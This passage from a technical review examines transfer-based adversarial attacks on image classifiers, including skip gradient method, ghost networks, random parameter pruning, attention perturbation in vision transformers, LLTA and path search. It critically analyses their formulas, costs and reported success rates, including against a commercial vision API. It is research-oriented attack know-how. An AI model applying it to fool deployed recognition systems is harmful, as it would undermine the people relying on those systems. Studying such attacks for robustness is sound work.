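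SGM also makes attacks on the surrogate itself more successful, but only when the attack takes one step. In Wu and colleagues' experiments at ε = 16, SGM raised the single-step success rate from 71.53% to 76.90% on the ResNet-152 surrogate and from 81.51% to 87.73% on the DenseNet-201 surrogate.

These gains are about as large as the single-step gains on other models. With examples from ResNet-152, SGM added between 1 and 6 points on the targets and 5.4 on ResNet-152 itself. With examples from DenseNet-201, it added roughly 6 to 9 points on the targets and 6.2 on DenseNet-201 itself. SGM therefore helps against every model when the attack takes a single large step, and this advantage is not specific to transfer.

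With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, a single step of the translation-invariant attack (TI), which smooths the gradient over neighbouring pixels, transferred better than SGM to VGG19, Inception-v3 and Inception-v4. But it also cut the success rate on ResNet-152 itself from 71.53% to 49.33%.

With ten steps, nearly every attack succeeds on the surrogate with or without SGM (99.87% with it and 99.91% without, for ResNet-152), so these success rates can't show SGM's effect there. On the other models, the average gain from SGM grows to about 30 points. A better direction for one long step can't account for most of this gain, because a ten-step attack recomputes the gradient at each step and depends much less on any single direction remaining accurate. SGM must also counteract the overfitting to the surrogate that makes iterated attacks transfer badly.

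### Whether more skip connections mean more transfer

Wu and colleagues draw the broader conclusion from their eight surrogates that adversarial examples transfer better from networks with more skip connections, especially with SGM. They present this as a warning about building ever deeper networks with skip connections. The evidence for this conclusion is much weaker than the evidence for SGM.

The pattern does hold within each family. Under SGM, adversarial examples from ResNet-34 transfer better than those from ResNet-18, and transfer improves with depth among the three larger ResNets and among the three DenseNets. The pattern is weaker without SGM. ResNet-101 has about twice as many skip connections as ResNet-50, but its transfer rate is only 0.18 points higher, which is well within the variation between runs.

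The most informative comparison is between ResNet-34 and ResNet-50, which both have 16 skip connections. With SGM, ResNet-34 reaches 43.43% and ResNet-50 only 36.71%. ResNet-34 also beats ResNet-101, which has 33 skip connections. The number of skip connections can't explain these differences. Each ResNet-34 module has two 3×3 convolutions, while each module in the larger networks has one 3×3 convolution between two 1×1 convolutions, and a skip connection that carries four times as many channels. Wu and colleagues therefore treat the two designs as separate families. But if block design can outweigh a doubling in the number of skip connections, it could also contribute to the gap between ResNets and DenseNets.

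That gap also looks larger than it should in the eight-surrogate comparison, because all the surrogates there used γ = 0.5, which is the best value for DenseNets but not for ResNets. At this setting, DenseNet-201 leads ResNet-152 by 20.6 points against Inception-v3. With γ = 0.2 for the ResNet, the lead shrinks to 8.3 points, slightly less than the 9.5 points under ordinary PGD. SGM does not widen DenseNet-201's average lead over the five targets the two surrogates share, which is 10.0 points with PGD and 8.2 with SGM.

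The number of skip connections also depends on how they are counted. Wu and colleagues say that DenseNet-201 has about 30 times as many as ResNet-152, which is roughly right if every pair of linked layers inside a dense block counts as one connection. But SGM applies its decay once per module, and DenseNet-201 has only about twice as many modules as ResNet-152.

The trend reversed against VGG19, where shallow surrogates transferred better than deep ones. For the methods without SGM, success dropped considerably between ResNet-18 and ResNet-152. Deeper surrogates did better against SENet-154 and Inception-v3. Wu and colleagues suspect that surrogates do best against targets of similar architecture, which is plausible but does not establish a general rule about skip connections.

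*Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) compared pretrained ImageNet models using an iterated attack at ε = 15. Examples from ResNet-18 fooled a 13-layer VGG 58.0% of the time, compared with 41.6% for examples from ResNet-101. Against DenseNet-161, examples from ResNet-101 were more successful, at 43.2% compared with 35.8% for ResNet-18. Across a wider range of surrogates, examples from accurate models with few parameters transferred best to a 19-layer VGG.

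In the same study, Wu, Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of depth in fully connected networks without skip connections, trained to read handwritten digits. Single-step examples from a network with two hidden layers fooled one with four layers 48.3% of the time, while examples from a network with eight layers fooled it only 29.0% of the time. Depth alone can therefore affect transfer considerably. In these networks, greater depth in the source network reduced transfer, whereas Wu and colleagues propose that skip connections increase it.

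Other studies suggest that a moderate depth is often best. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) tested ResNet surrogates of several depths on practical image recognition tasks. ResNet-18 beat ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 against gender classifiers, but the three were about equal against object classifiers. Against a local VGG-16, a ResNet of intermediate depth beat both simpler and deeper ones. VGG surrogates, which have no skip connections, showed the same pattern. ResNet-18 was also the strongest surrogate in *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020). *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025) reported that, in an input-transformation attack, ResNet-18 beat ResNet-101 against several targets, including ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121.

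*Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Model Architecture* (Fan, Guo and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to a controlled test because it holds the block design fixed. It uses small CIFAR-10 networks built as grids of ResNet-18's standard residual blocks, with varying numbers of rows (depth) and columns (width). Transfer peaked at a depth of three blocks and then declined. Widening the grid from two columns to four raised the success rate of the iterated attack from 57.6% to 62.6%, but a fifth column lowered it to 61.9%. More blocks bring more skip connections, so these results also contradict a simple rule that more skip connections improve transfer. All the grids had skip connections, however, so comparing them can't show what happens when there are none. Fan and colleagues also used GoogLeNet, which has no skip connections, as a surrogate, but it differs from the grids in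 many other ways.

Comparisons with VGGs, which lack skip connections, give contradictory results. Su and colleagues tested transfer between every pair of 18 ImageNet models, and VGG-16 and VGG-19 were clearly the best surrogates under every attack they tried, ahead of three ResNets and three DenseNets. They suggest this is because later architectures grew out of VGG's simple stack of convolutions. Wu, Zhu and colleagues found nearly the reverse. Examples from their 13-layer VGG fooled DenseNet-121 only 15.9% of the time, while examples from DenseNet-121 fooled the VGG 58.7% of the time. Their VGGs used batch normalisation, and their perturbation budget was much smaller than Su and colleagues'. Su and colleagues used budgets from 0.1 to 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1, where the usual budget of 16 out of 255 is about 0.06. Either difference might affect the results, but neither study isolates its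 effect.

None of these studies trains the same network with and without skip connections and compares the two as surrogates, and no published experiment appears to do so. Such an experiment would need networks with the same depth, width, training data and module design, and preferably several training runs of each. Wu and colleagues ran the attack five times on one trained copy of each architecture, so their results don't show how much two separately trained ResNet-34s would differ. The networks would also need similar accuracy, because Wu, Zhu and colleagues found that accuracy affects transfer. Matching accuracy should be feasible at moderate depth but hard at 152 layers, where training depends on skip connections.

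Without such an experiment, the claim that skip connections make a network a better surrogate remains unproved. Wu and colleagues did show that, in a network that already has skip connections, reducing the share of the gradient that comes through the residual modules improves transfer. This improvement may not depend on skip connections, because Wang, Mo and colleagues later got a similar one with Inception-v3, which has none, by weakening the gradient on its longer branches.

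## Random changes to skip connections

Before SGM, Li, Bai and colleagues developed a method that changes the skip connections instead of the residual modules. In *Learning Transferable Adversarial Examples via Ghost Networks* (2020, first posted in 2018), they multiplied each skip connection of a trained network by a random number near 1 and attacked a different variant at every step. They called the variants ghost networks because the attacker never trains or stores them. On average, the random changes give the skip connections no advantage.

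### Skip connection erosion

Erosion replaces each block of the trained network with

$$z_{i+1} = \lambda_{i+1}\, z_i + f_{i+1}(z_i), \qquad \lambda_{i+1} \sim U[1-\Lambda,\, 1+\Lambda].$$

The attacker draws a separate λ for each skip connection from a uniform distribution centred on 1. Λ sets the strength of the erosion, and the residual modules keep their trained weights. With three blocks, the output is

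$$z_3 = \lambda_3\lambda_2\lambda_1 z_0 + \lambda_3\lambda_2 f_1(z_0) + \lambda_3 f_2(z_1) + f_3(z_2),$$

and the gradient at the input of the first block is

$$g\,(\lambda_3 I+J_3)(\lambda_2 I+J_2)(\lambda_1 I+J_1)$$

$$= \lambda_3\lambda_2\lambda_1\, g + \lambda_3\lambda_2\, gJ_1 + \lambda_3\lambda_1\, gJ_2 + \lambda_2\lambda_1\, gJ_3 + \lambda_3\, gJ_2J_1 + \lambda_2\, gJ_3J_1 + \lambda_1\, gJ_3J_2 + gJ_3J_2J_1.$$

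Each path's weight is the product of the λs on the skip connections it takes, whereas SGM's factors come from the modules. The λs are independent and average 1, so if $g$ and the $J$s stay fixed, every path has an average weight of 1. Erosion therefore does not systematically favour short paths.

Randomly scaling the skip connections makes the weights of short paths vary more, because short paths take more skip connections. In a ResNet-50 with Λ = 0.22, the value Li and colleagues used, the weight of the all-skip path has a standard deviation of 0.54, compared with 0.37 for a path through eight of the sixteen residual blocks. The change at any one block is small. A ghost network scales the skip connection by a factor between 0.78 and 1.22, while the equivalent factor for SGM with γ = 0.2 is 5.

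Erosion also changes the forward pass, so the activations, the loss and all the $J$s differ from one ghost to the next. Unlike with SGM, the attacker follows the true gradient of a slightly altered network. Over many steps, an attack that keeps switching ghosts approximately raises the average loss over the whole family of ghosts.

### How much to erode

Ghosts are useful only if they still classify images reasonably well and differ from one another. Li and colleagues checked both on the ImageNet validation set. Accuracy fell as Λ rose, and for each network they chose the Λ at which accuracy had dropped by about 10%: 0.22 for ResNet-50, 0.16 for ResNet-101 and 0.12 for ResNet-152.

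Deeper networks tolerate less erosion at each block because the factors multiply from block to block. With these values of Λ, the standard deviation of the all-skip path's weight is 0.54 for ResNet-50 (16 blocks), 0.57 for ResNet-101 (33 blocks) and 0.52 for ResNet-152 (50 blocks). The accuracy rule thus allows nearly the same total disturbance along the skip connections in all three networks.

To measure diversity, Li and colleagues compared the class probabilities that two networks give for the same image. If these are $X$ and $Y$, and $Z$ is their average, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is

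$$\mathrm{JSD}(X\,\|\,Y) = \tfrac12 D(X\,\|\,Z) + \tfrac12 D(Y\,\|\,Z),$$

where $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Three ghosts of one ResNet-50 differed from one another about as much as three separately trained ResNet-50s did, or more. But two networks can also disagree because both are making more mistakes, and the measure doesn't compare their gradients. Ghosts could pass this test without differing in the ways that an attacker's targets differ.

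### One ghost and many ghosts

Attacks on several networks usually run all of them at every step and combine their outputs, so ten networks take ten times as much computation as one. Li and colleagues instead attack one ghost at each step and replace it at the next, a method they call a longitudinal ensemble. This takes about as much computation as an ordinary attack on one network, because drawing the random numbers for each new ghost takes almost no time.

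They tested the method on 5,000 ImageNet images with ten steps and ε = 8, half the usual budget. The table gives average transfer success rates in percent, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The eight targets include three adversarially trained models, which helps explain the low rates.

| What the attacker uses | Ghosts in all | Relative cost | I-FGSM | MI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original ResNet-50 | 0 | 1 | 16.3 | 29.4 |
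| One fixed ghost | 1 | 1 | 8.4 | 17.4 |
| Ten ghosts, one per step | 10 | 1 | 23.4 | 39.4 |
| The same ten ghosts at every step | 10 | 10 | 28.8 | 44.5 |
| Ten new ghosts at every step | 100 | 10 | 35.9 | 50.6 |

Attacking a single ghost halves the success rate of I-FGSM. The rate fell, by varying amounts, with all six surrogates that Li and colleagues tried, with and without momentum. Erosion alone therefore makes a network a worse surrogate, so the gain must come from averaging over many variants. The last two rows support this. Both attacks use ten ghosts per step and require the same amount of computation, but renewing the ghosts raises the success rate from 28.8% to 35.9%.

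The improvement from SGM has a different source, because SGM uses one unchanged network without averaging. Li and colleagues kept the mean of λ at 1 throughout, so their experiments don't show whether random factors that favoured the skip connections would work better.

### Ghosts as a substitute for trained models

Li and colleagues concluded that an attacker needs many different networks but need not train them separately. They tested this with three separately trained ResNet-50s, averaging success over all nine models, including the surrogate's own architecture. Attacking the three together with I-FGSM succeeded on 33.6% of images. Attacking thirty ghosts of just one of them, three per step, succeeded on 38.3% with the same amount of computation. Using all three trained networks to make the thirty ghosts raised this only to 41.1%.

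Ghosts also improve attacks that already use several architectures. Li and colleagues attacked five of their six ordinary models together and tested the adversarial examples on the sixth. Using ghosts of the five raised I-FGSM's success from 71.1% to 80.2% when the sixth was ResNet-50, and from 60.0% to 73.2% when it was Inception-v3. They also added ghosts to the winning attack from a 2017 NeurIPS adversarial competition, which raised its average success against the top three defences from 33.6% to 39.6%.

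In their 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues report success rates of 43.9% for ghost networks, 38.3% for momentum (MI) alone and 46.5% for SGM, averaged over thirteen models and defences, including the surrogate. The gap between ghost networks and SGM comes almost entirely from one target, the Swin transformer. The reported rate for ghost networks on Swin is 9.9%, which is lower than the 15.7% for plain I-FGSM and may be a misprint. Without Swin, the averages are 46.7% for ghost networks and 46.9% for SGM.

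Wang and colleagues rank ghosts among attacks that use four surrogates with different architectures, and attribute their weak results to a lack of diversity. The comparison looks uneven, because the ghosts probably all came from ResNet-50. This is likely because they succeed on only 51.6% of images against Inception-v3, one of the four supposed surrogates, while the simplest four-model attack succeeds on 99.5%.

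Even so, the four-model attack also does much better on models that neither attack used as a surrogate. It reaches 32.2% on ViT and 52.6% on PiT, another vision transformer, compared with 18.2% and 29.3% for the other attack. This fits the results of Li and colleagues if ghosts can replace additional models of the same architecture but not models of different architectures.

### Variants of networks without skip connections

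For networks with no skip connections, Li and colleagues used dropout erosion. Dropout is a training technique that sets randomly chosen values inside a network to zero. Here the attacker applies it to an already trained network, at every layer:

$$x_{l+1} = f_l\!\left(\frac{r_l * x_l}{1-\Lambda}\right).$$

In this formula, $x_l$ is the input to layer $f_l$, and $r_l$ is a random pattern of ones and zeros in which a share Λ of the entries is zero. Dividing by $1-\Lambda$ keeps the expected input the same. Zeroing a value also blocks the gradient at that position. The same 10% rule gave a Λ of 0.006 for Inception-v3 and 0.012 for Inception-v4. Dropping values throughout the network mattered, because switching on only its existing dropout layers did not improve transfer in preliminary tests.

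Dropout erosion gave the same pattern as skip connection erosion. With Inception-v3 and I-FGSM, a single ghost cut the success rate from 5.3% to 1.7%. Ten ghosts used in turn raised it to 6.3%, and a hundred to 12.3%. The corresponding figures for Inception-v4 were 7.3%, 1.9%, 10.0% and 19.4%. Using one ghost per step helped less than with ResNet-50, but averaging over enough variants clearly works without skip connections. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) proposes that both kinds of erosion work by weakening the interactions between changes to different pixels.

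### Conflicting results on targeted attacks

The attacks described so far succeed if the target model makes any mistake. A targeted attack succeeds only if the target model chooses one particular wrong class, which is much harder to achieve on another model.

Qin, Fan and colleagues tested skip connection erosion on such attacks in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022). Their own method, RAP, looks for adversarial examples that still work after a further, worst-case change to the image. They used a ResNet-50 surrogate, 1,000 images, ε = 16 and 400 steps. Their baseline combined momentum, translation-invariant smoothing and random resizing. The table gives targeted success rates in percent.

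| Attack | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 74.9 | 62.8 | 10.9 |
| Baseline, averaging ten random resizings per step | 76.9 | 66.9 | 11.2 |
| Baseline with ghosts | 85.9 | 80.7 | 24.9 |
| Baseline with ghosts and RAP | 89.6 | 87.7 | 49.7 |

Qin and colleagues tested random resizing separately, as a comparison for RAP, but the test is also a useful control for ghost networks. Averaging over ten versions of the image at each step barely helps, even though it needs ten times as many gradients, while changing the network helps much more. Ghost networks must therefore provide a kind of variation that random resizing does not, and do more than smooth out noise in the gradient.

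Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RaPA*, later got a conflicting result. They also made targeted attacks from a ResNet-50 with ε = 16, and averaged success over 16 models. A stronger form of random resizing (RDI) reached 42.0% without ghosts but only 29.7% with them. The two studies' baselines are close where they overlap. With ordinary random resizing, for example, Su, Li and colleagues report 77.3% on DenseNet-121, and Qin and colleagues report 74.9%. The conflict therefore more likely comes from how each group applied the ghosts. One difference is that Su, Li and colleagues averaged five gradients per step for their other attacks, but describe ghosts as using one new model per step. They do not report their value of Λ.

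### Pruning parameters at random

Su, Li and colleagues make variants differently. Their attack, RaPA, sets a small, randomly chosen share of the surrogate's parameters to zero and averages the gradients of five such variants at each step. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, they zeroed 5% of the parameters in selected layers. RaPA's average targeted success rate on six transformer-based models was then 45.0%, compared with 33.3% for the best earlier attack.

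The idea came from a test of how much adversarial examples depend on the details of one network. Su, Li and colleagues made examples with seven existing attacks, then removed the 0.5% of the surrogate's parameters that mattered most to each example. The success rate on the surrogate fell from about 98% to between 16% and 51%. Removing the least important 0.5% had almost no effect. Examples made with RaPA still succeeded 64.5% of the time after the most important parameters were removed. Damage to the network may explain part of the fall, but it cannot easily explain why RaPA's examples succeeded more often.

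However, removing the most important parameters during the attack did not help. The success rate was 0.2% when the attacker removed 1% of them. It rose to 38.9% when the attacker removed only 0.001%, but this was still below the RDI baseline. Damaging the surrogate is not useful in itself, as was also the case with a single ghost.

It also matters which layers change. Pruning only the normalisation layers gave an average success rate of 72.1%, while pruning only the final linear layer gave 41.1%, about the same as RDI alone. Every path through a ResNet-50 passes through the final layer, but 48 of its 53 normalisation layers are inside residual modules, where changing them alters what only some paths contribute. This suggests that useful variation has to change the balance between paths, but it isn't conclusive because the experiment also compared pruning one layer with pruning 53.

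Unlike skip connection erosion, RaPA slightly favours the skip connections, because Su, Li and colleagues' formula does not scale up the surviving parameters to compensate for the pruned ones. A module in a ResNet-50 has three normalisation layers, so if everything else stays fixed, pruning 5% of their parameters leaves about 86% of the module's gradient on average. This resembles SGM with γ = 0.86, a much milder reduction than Wu and colleagues used.

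Su, Li and colleagues measured transfer at pruning rates from 1% to 9% and found that it peaked at 5%. As the rate rose, the variants' predictions differed more but their accuracy fell, so the best rate was a compromise. Li and colleagues had guessed at the same compromise when they accepted a 10% loss of accuracy.

### Random changes inside vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and passes them through alternating attention blocks, which share information between patches, and feed-forward blocks, which process each patch separately. Every block has a skip connection around it, so dropping an attention block is the same operation as deleting a residual module.

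In *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* (2025), Ren, Zhao and colleagues dropped attention blocks at random while attacking transformer surrogates. On average over 13 targets and five runs, dropping a few blocks improved transfer, but dropping too many could harm it. The gain was small, which they attributed to the amount of information lost with each block.

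They had more success multiplying the entries of the attention maps, which set how much each patch draws on every other, by random numbers from $U(1-d, 1+d)$. The formula is similar to the one for skip connection erosion, but $d$ is 25 or 30, so most of the factors are far from 1. After the multiplication, a softmax turns each row back into positive weights that sum to 1. Ren and colleagues argue that large factors push these weights towards 0 or 1, where the softmax passes back almost no gradient. If so, the method weakens the gradient through the attention maps as well as randomising them, and randomness alone can't explain its success.

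Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Computation Redundancy in ViTs to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, made a finer change by setting randomly chosen attention scores to zero. They varied the share set to zero from 10% to 90%. Attack success on the surrogate stayed high until the share reached about 40%, then declined. On other models, it rose and then fell, peaking at a share that depended on the target.

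They also applied dropout to the feed-forward blocks, but averaged the outputs of several randomly thinned copies within a single forward pass. Transfer improved with more copies, up to five, the most they tested. The best dropout rate was 30%, and higher rates needed more copies to offset the damage. So averaging compensates for weaker variants here too, but inside the network rather than across the steps of the attack.

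These studies all had to decide how much randomness to use. Cao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *ViT-EnsembleAttack*, automated the choice for four transformer surrogates. They randomly dropped attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention block), rescaled attention scores or mixed the features of the feed-forward blocks. For each surrogate and each type of change, they used Bayesian optimisation, a search method for functions that are slow to evaluate, to find the settings whose adversarial examples best fooled the other three surrogates. This replaces Li and colleagues' accuracy rule with a direct measurement of transfer, and lets the average scaling factor differ from 1 if that helps. The full attack beat the best earlier ensemble method by an average of 15.3 percentage points on convolutional targets, though it also reweighted the surrogates and took larger steps.

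## Searching for the best weight on each path

SGM uses the same decay factor for every residual module, so an attacker can favour short paths over long ones but can't favour one module over another. With a separate factor for each module, the gradient becomes

$$\tilde g = g\,(I+\gamma_L J_L)\cdots(I+\gamma_1 J_1),$$

and the weight of each path is the product of the factors of the modules on it. In a network with three blocks, the term $gJ_3J_1$ has weight $\gamma_3\gamma_1$. The attacker still can't choose every path's weight independently, because three factors fix the weights of all eight paths. But setting $\gamma_3$ to 0.1 and the other two to 1, for example, weakens every path through the last module, whatever its length, and leaves the rest alone.

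With only five possible weights for each of the 16 modules in a ResNet-50, there are about 150 billion combinations. The attacker therefore needs a search procedure and a way to score each combination without access to the target model.

### Smoothing the activations and weakening the later layers

Zhu, Sun and Li introduced the Intrinsic Adversarial Attack (IAA) in *Rethinking Adversarial Transferability from a Data Distribution Perspective* (2022). They smooth the surrogate's activation function and reduce the influence of its later layers, so that the attack points more nearly in the direction that makes an image less typical of its class. In their 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues describe the two changes more exactly. A softplus function replaces each ReLU, and a factor λ multiplies the output of the residual module:

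$$z_{i+1} = z_i + \lambda f_{i+1}(z_i), \qquad \mathrm{softplus}_\beta(u) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\left(1+e^{\beta u}\right).$$

Bayesian optimisation chooses λ and β to give the best alignment with that direction. IAA is supposed to weaken the later layers in particular, so λ presumably varies with depth.

Softplus approaches ReLU as β grows, but it has no hard cut-off. At $u = -0.1$, a ReLU blocks the gradient, while a softplus with β = 10 passes back 27% of it. This lets more gradient through the residual modules, a side effect that Guo and colleagues had to correct in linear backpropagation. In IAA, a λ below 1 can offset this increase.

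Taken literally, these formulas change both the forward and backward passes. The attacker would then follow the true gradient of an altered network, as with ghost networks, and every $J_i$ would differ from its value in the original. *Backpropagation Path Search On Adversarial Transferability* (Xu, Gu and colleagues, 2023) instead describes IAA as a search over SGM's decay factors and a linear version of ReLU. In that paper's own attack, both affect only the backward pass. IAA seems more likely to change the forward pass too, because softplus differs from ReLU in its values as well as its derivative, but the two descriptions are not enough to be sure.

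### Random decay factors for each task

Fang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Learn Transferable Attack*, left the forward pass unchanged, as SGM does, and gave each residual layer its own decay factor. Their attack, LLTA, has 12 factors for a ResNet-50 and 4 for a ResNet-18. Each network has four more residual blocks than factors, so LLTA apparently has no separate factor for the first block of each of the four stages.

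At each of the ten attack steps, the attacker sets every factor to 0.5, then adjusts the factors over five rounds to make the gradient at the input smaller. In each round, the attacker tries five random changes to the factors and applies a weighted average of them, with more weight on changes that shrink the gradient.

The attacker then sets up 30 tasks. Each task pairs a version of the image, randomly resized half the time, with its own set of decay factors. These are made by adding a random number between −0.5 and 0.5 to each tuned factor. The attacker uses 20 of the tasks to build a trial perturbation, averaging the gradients from some of them and taking one full-sized step in that direction. The attacker then computes the gradients for the other 10 tasks from the new position. After repeating this process five times, the attacker combines the average gradients from both groups to get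 the direction of the real step. This is a form of meta-learning, and it favours directions that still work under weightings not used to choose them.

With a ResNet-50 surrogate and ε = 16, LLTA had an average success rate of 86.7% against eleven other normally trained models, compared with 77.2% for SGM. Fang and colleagues also tested 100 adversarial examples on Google's Cloud Vision service, and counted an attack as successful if the original top label no longer appeared in the returned list. LLTA succeeded on 42%, linear backpropagation on 37% and SGM on 22%.

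They then removed parts of LLTA one at a time. The table gives the average success rates on the same eleven models, in percent.

| Version of LLTA, with ResNet-50 as surrogate | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Complete | 86.67 |
| Without random resizing | 84.32 |
| Random factors without tuning | 80.38 |
| Without meta-learning | 74.43 |
| Tuned factors without random changes | 71.07 |
| Without any decay factors | 57.95 |

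The random changes contribute much more than the tuning. A single tuned set of factors did worse than SGM's one hand-picked factor (71.1% against 77.2%), despite also using random resizing and meta-learning. So most of LLTA's advantage comes from averaging over many weightings, much as ghost networks gain from averaging over many variants.

The weak result for the tuned factors is not surprising, given the score that Fang and colleagues used to choose them. They argued that a smaller gradient makes the loss closer to linear, which should help transfer, and supported this with the bound

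$$|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-\delta^{\top}\nabla_x\ell(x)| \;\le\; |\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)| + |\delta^{\top}\nabla_x\ell(x)|.$$

But the decay factors act only in the backward pass, so they don't change the curvature of the loss, and shrinking the modified gradient can't make the surrogate more linear. If every module passes back a fraction $r$ of the gradient and nothing cancels, the total size is $(1+\gamma_1 r)\cdots(1+\gamma_L r)$, which is smallest when every factor is zero. The score then improves as the factors move towards the all-skip path, which in a standard ResNet gives most pixels no gradient. With only five rounds of tuning, the factors probably stop well short of zero.

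Separate factors for each layer helped only modestly. Fang and colleagues report an average of 83.39% with one factor for the whole network, 84.83% with four and 86.56% with one per residual layer. (The last figure is midway between their results for ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, so these are apparently averages over the two surrogates.)

LLTA also needs much more computation than SGM, with at least 75 gradient computations per step (25 to tune the factors and 50 for the second group of tasks) compared with one. Part of its lead over SGM comes from random resizing, which SGM can use too. With random resizing and momentum, SGM reached 88.3% from the ResNet-50, while LLTA with momentum reached 92.2%.

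### Splitting a convolution into two parts

Backpropagation Path Search (PAS), the attack of Xu and colleagues, scores a set of weights by how well the resulting examples transfer to another model. It also gives the attacker more weights to adjust, including one inside each convolution. An ordinary convolution has no skip connection, so they write its kernel $k$ as the sum of a fixed skip kernel $S$ and a remainder $k - S$. Because convolution is linear in its kernel, the two parts together give exactly the original output:

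$$\mathrm{conv}(z;k) = \mathrm{conv}(z;S) + \mathrm{conv}(z;k-S).$$

The skip kernel $S$ is 1 at its centre for every pair of input and output channels, and 0 everywhere else. It therefore adds up the input channels at each position and sends the same sum to every output channel. In the backward pass, the attacker leaves the gradient through $S$ unchanged and multiplies the gradient through $k - S$ by a weight γ between 0 and 1. The implementation is the same as for SGM, with a constant that restores the forward value.

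The fixed part looks like a skip connection, but it behaves differently. Write $K$ and $C$ for the matrices of derivatives of the original convolution and the skip kernel. The modified derivative is

$$C + \gamma(K - C) = \gamma K + (1-\gamma)\,C.$$

So γ mixes the convolution's real gradient with an artificial one. At γ = 1, the attacker uses ordinary backpropagation. At γ = 0, every input channel receives the same gradient, the sum over all output channels, regardless of the layer's trained weights.

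For example, a 1×1 convolution with two input and two output channels might compute $0.2x_1 - 0.1x_2$ as its first output and $0.05x_1 + 0.3x_2$ as its second. If the gradient at the outputs is 3 and −1, ordinary backpropagation gives 0.55 for $x_1$ and −0.6 for $x_2$. The skip kernel gives 2 for both. With γ = 0.5, the results are about 1.28 and 0.70, so the gradient for $x_2$ changes sign.

SGM reweights paths that already exist in the trained network, whereas PAS creates a skip path by splitting a convolution. In the forward pass, the $-S$ in the remainder cancels the skip part exactly. The skip part affects the gradient only because the attacker weakens the remainder, which leaves some of the skip part uncancelled. PAS therefore applies more widely than SGM, since an attacker can split the convolutions of any network, with or without skip connections. For the same reason, an improvement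 from splitting convolutions is not direct evidence about the network's own short paths.

### The search and its cost

Xu and colleagues combine the split convolutions with a separate SGM factor for each residual module and a linearised ReLU adapted from Guo and colleagues. They represent the result as a directed acyclic graph (one-way links without loops) in which each adjustable link has a weight. Giving every convolution and every residual module of a ResNet-50 its own weight results in 69 weights.

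The search runs 2,000 trials for each surrogate. In each trial, the attacker uses Bayesian optimisation to choose a set of weights based on the scores of earlier trials, then uses those weights to make one-step adversarial examples from 256 images, with the full perturbation budget. The score is the share of these examples that a validation model, normally VGG19, misclassifies. After the search, the attacker uses the highest-scoring weights in the ten-step attack on all images and all targets.

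One-step attacks transfer differently from ten-step attacks, so they could give a misleading ranking of the weights. Xu and colleagues checked this with two sets of weights whose success rates differed by 5 points on the test set. They measured both with one to ten attack steps, and the gap remained at every number of steps. This check is useful but limited to a single pair.

The number of images also limits how finely the search can rank weights. Xu and colleagues apply a chi-square test, which compares two success rates as if they came from separate samples. When the rates are near 50%, a difference is significant at the 95% level only if it is at least

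$$\sqrt{\frac{3.841}{2N}},$$

where $N$ is the number of images. With 256 images this is 8.7 percentage points. (The paper's appendix gives $N$ as 200, which makes it 9.8.) If every trial uses the same images, the comparisons will be somewhat more precise than this. Even so, the winner of 2,000 trials probably owes part of its score to luck. That doesn't inflate the reported results, which come from a separate test set, but it does mean that many different sets of weights could have won.

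Xu and colleagues report that the search takes about 20 times as much computation as a ten-step attack on 1,000 images. A full run of 2,000 trials on 256 images would need 512,000 gradient computations, about 51 times the 10,000 in that attack. Their figure may be lower because they divide computation among trials with Hyperband, which can stop poor trials early. The attacker runs the search only once per surrogate, so for 5,000 images it takes about four times as much computation as the attack.

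### Results against other models

The table compares PAS with earlier attacks, using ResNet-152 as the surrogate and 5,000 ImageNet images. The figures are transfer success rates in percent.

| Attack | DenseNet-201 | SENet-154 | Inception-v3 | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 51.00 | 26.32 | 23.50 | 22.58 | 18.72 |
| SGM | 82.76 | 61.90 | 53.16 | 49.24 | 43.30 |
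| IAA | 95.06 | 82.46 | 76.34 | 71.04 | 58.34 |
| PAS | 96.76 | 84.98 | 83.82 | 78.82 | 77.18 |

Against Inception-v3, the plain attack succeeds 23.50% of the time, SGM 53.16%, IAA 76.34% and PAS 83.82%. Averaged over the five targets, PAS's success rate is 7.7 percentage points higher than IAA's and 26.2 points higher than SGM's. Its lead over IAA is smallest on DenseNet-201, where both are close to 100%, and largest on Inception-ResNet-v2. With DenseNet-201 as the surrogate, the average lead over IAA falls to 3.2 points.

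Xu and colleagues copied the figures for earlier attacks from the original papers instead of running the attacks themselves, explaining that the methods use different settings. The copying introduced at least one discrepancy. For SGM from DenseNet-121 against one adversarially trained model, Fang and colleagues report 25.5%, but Xu and colleagues give 22.5%. The studies may also have prepared their images differently, which is a larger concern. Even within Wu and colleagues' work, SGM's success rate from ResNet-152 to Inception-v3 differed by 4 percentage points between two experiments.

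Differences of this size could explain IAA's deficit from DenseNet-201, but not SGM's 26-point deficit. IAA's lead over SGM also depends on the set-up. The lead is 23 points in the copied figures, but it was 9 points when Wang and colleagues ran both methods under the same conditions, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and momentum as the default base. In that test, IAA reached 55.2% on Inception-v3 and SGM reached 45.9%.

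### What each set of weights contributes

The ablation is more informative than the comparison with other papers because Xu and colleagues ran every version themselves. They used ResNet-50 as the surrogate and averaged the results across the normally trained targets.

| Weights used | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Random weights on all paths | 33.34 |
| Searched weights on residual modules only | 57.36 |
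| Searched weights on convolutions only | 76.16 |
| Searched weights on everything | 90.43 |

Random weights do badly in PAS, although untuned random factors still gave 80% in LLTA. Fang and colleagues averaged over many random sets at each step, and their factors only reweighted residual modules. A random draw in PAS also replaces much of the real gradient in the convolutions with channel sums. Giving the attacker more paths is therefore no advantage without the search.

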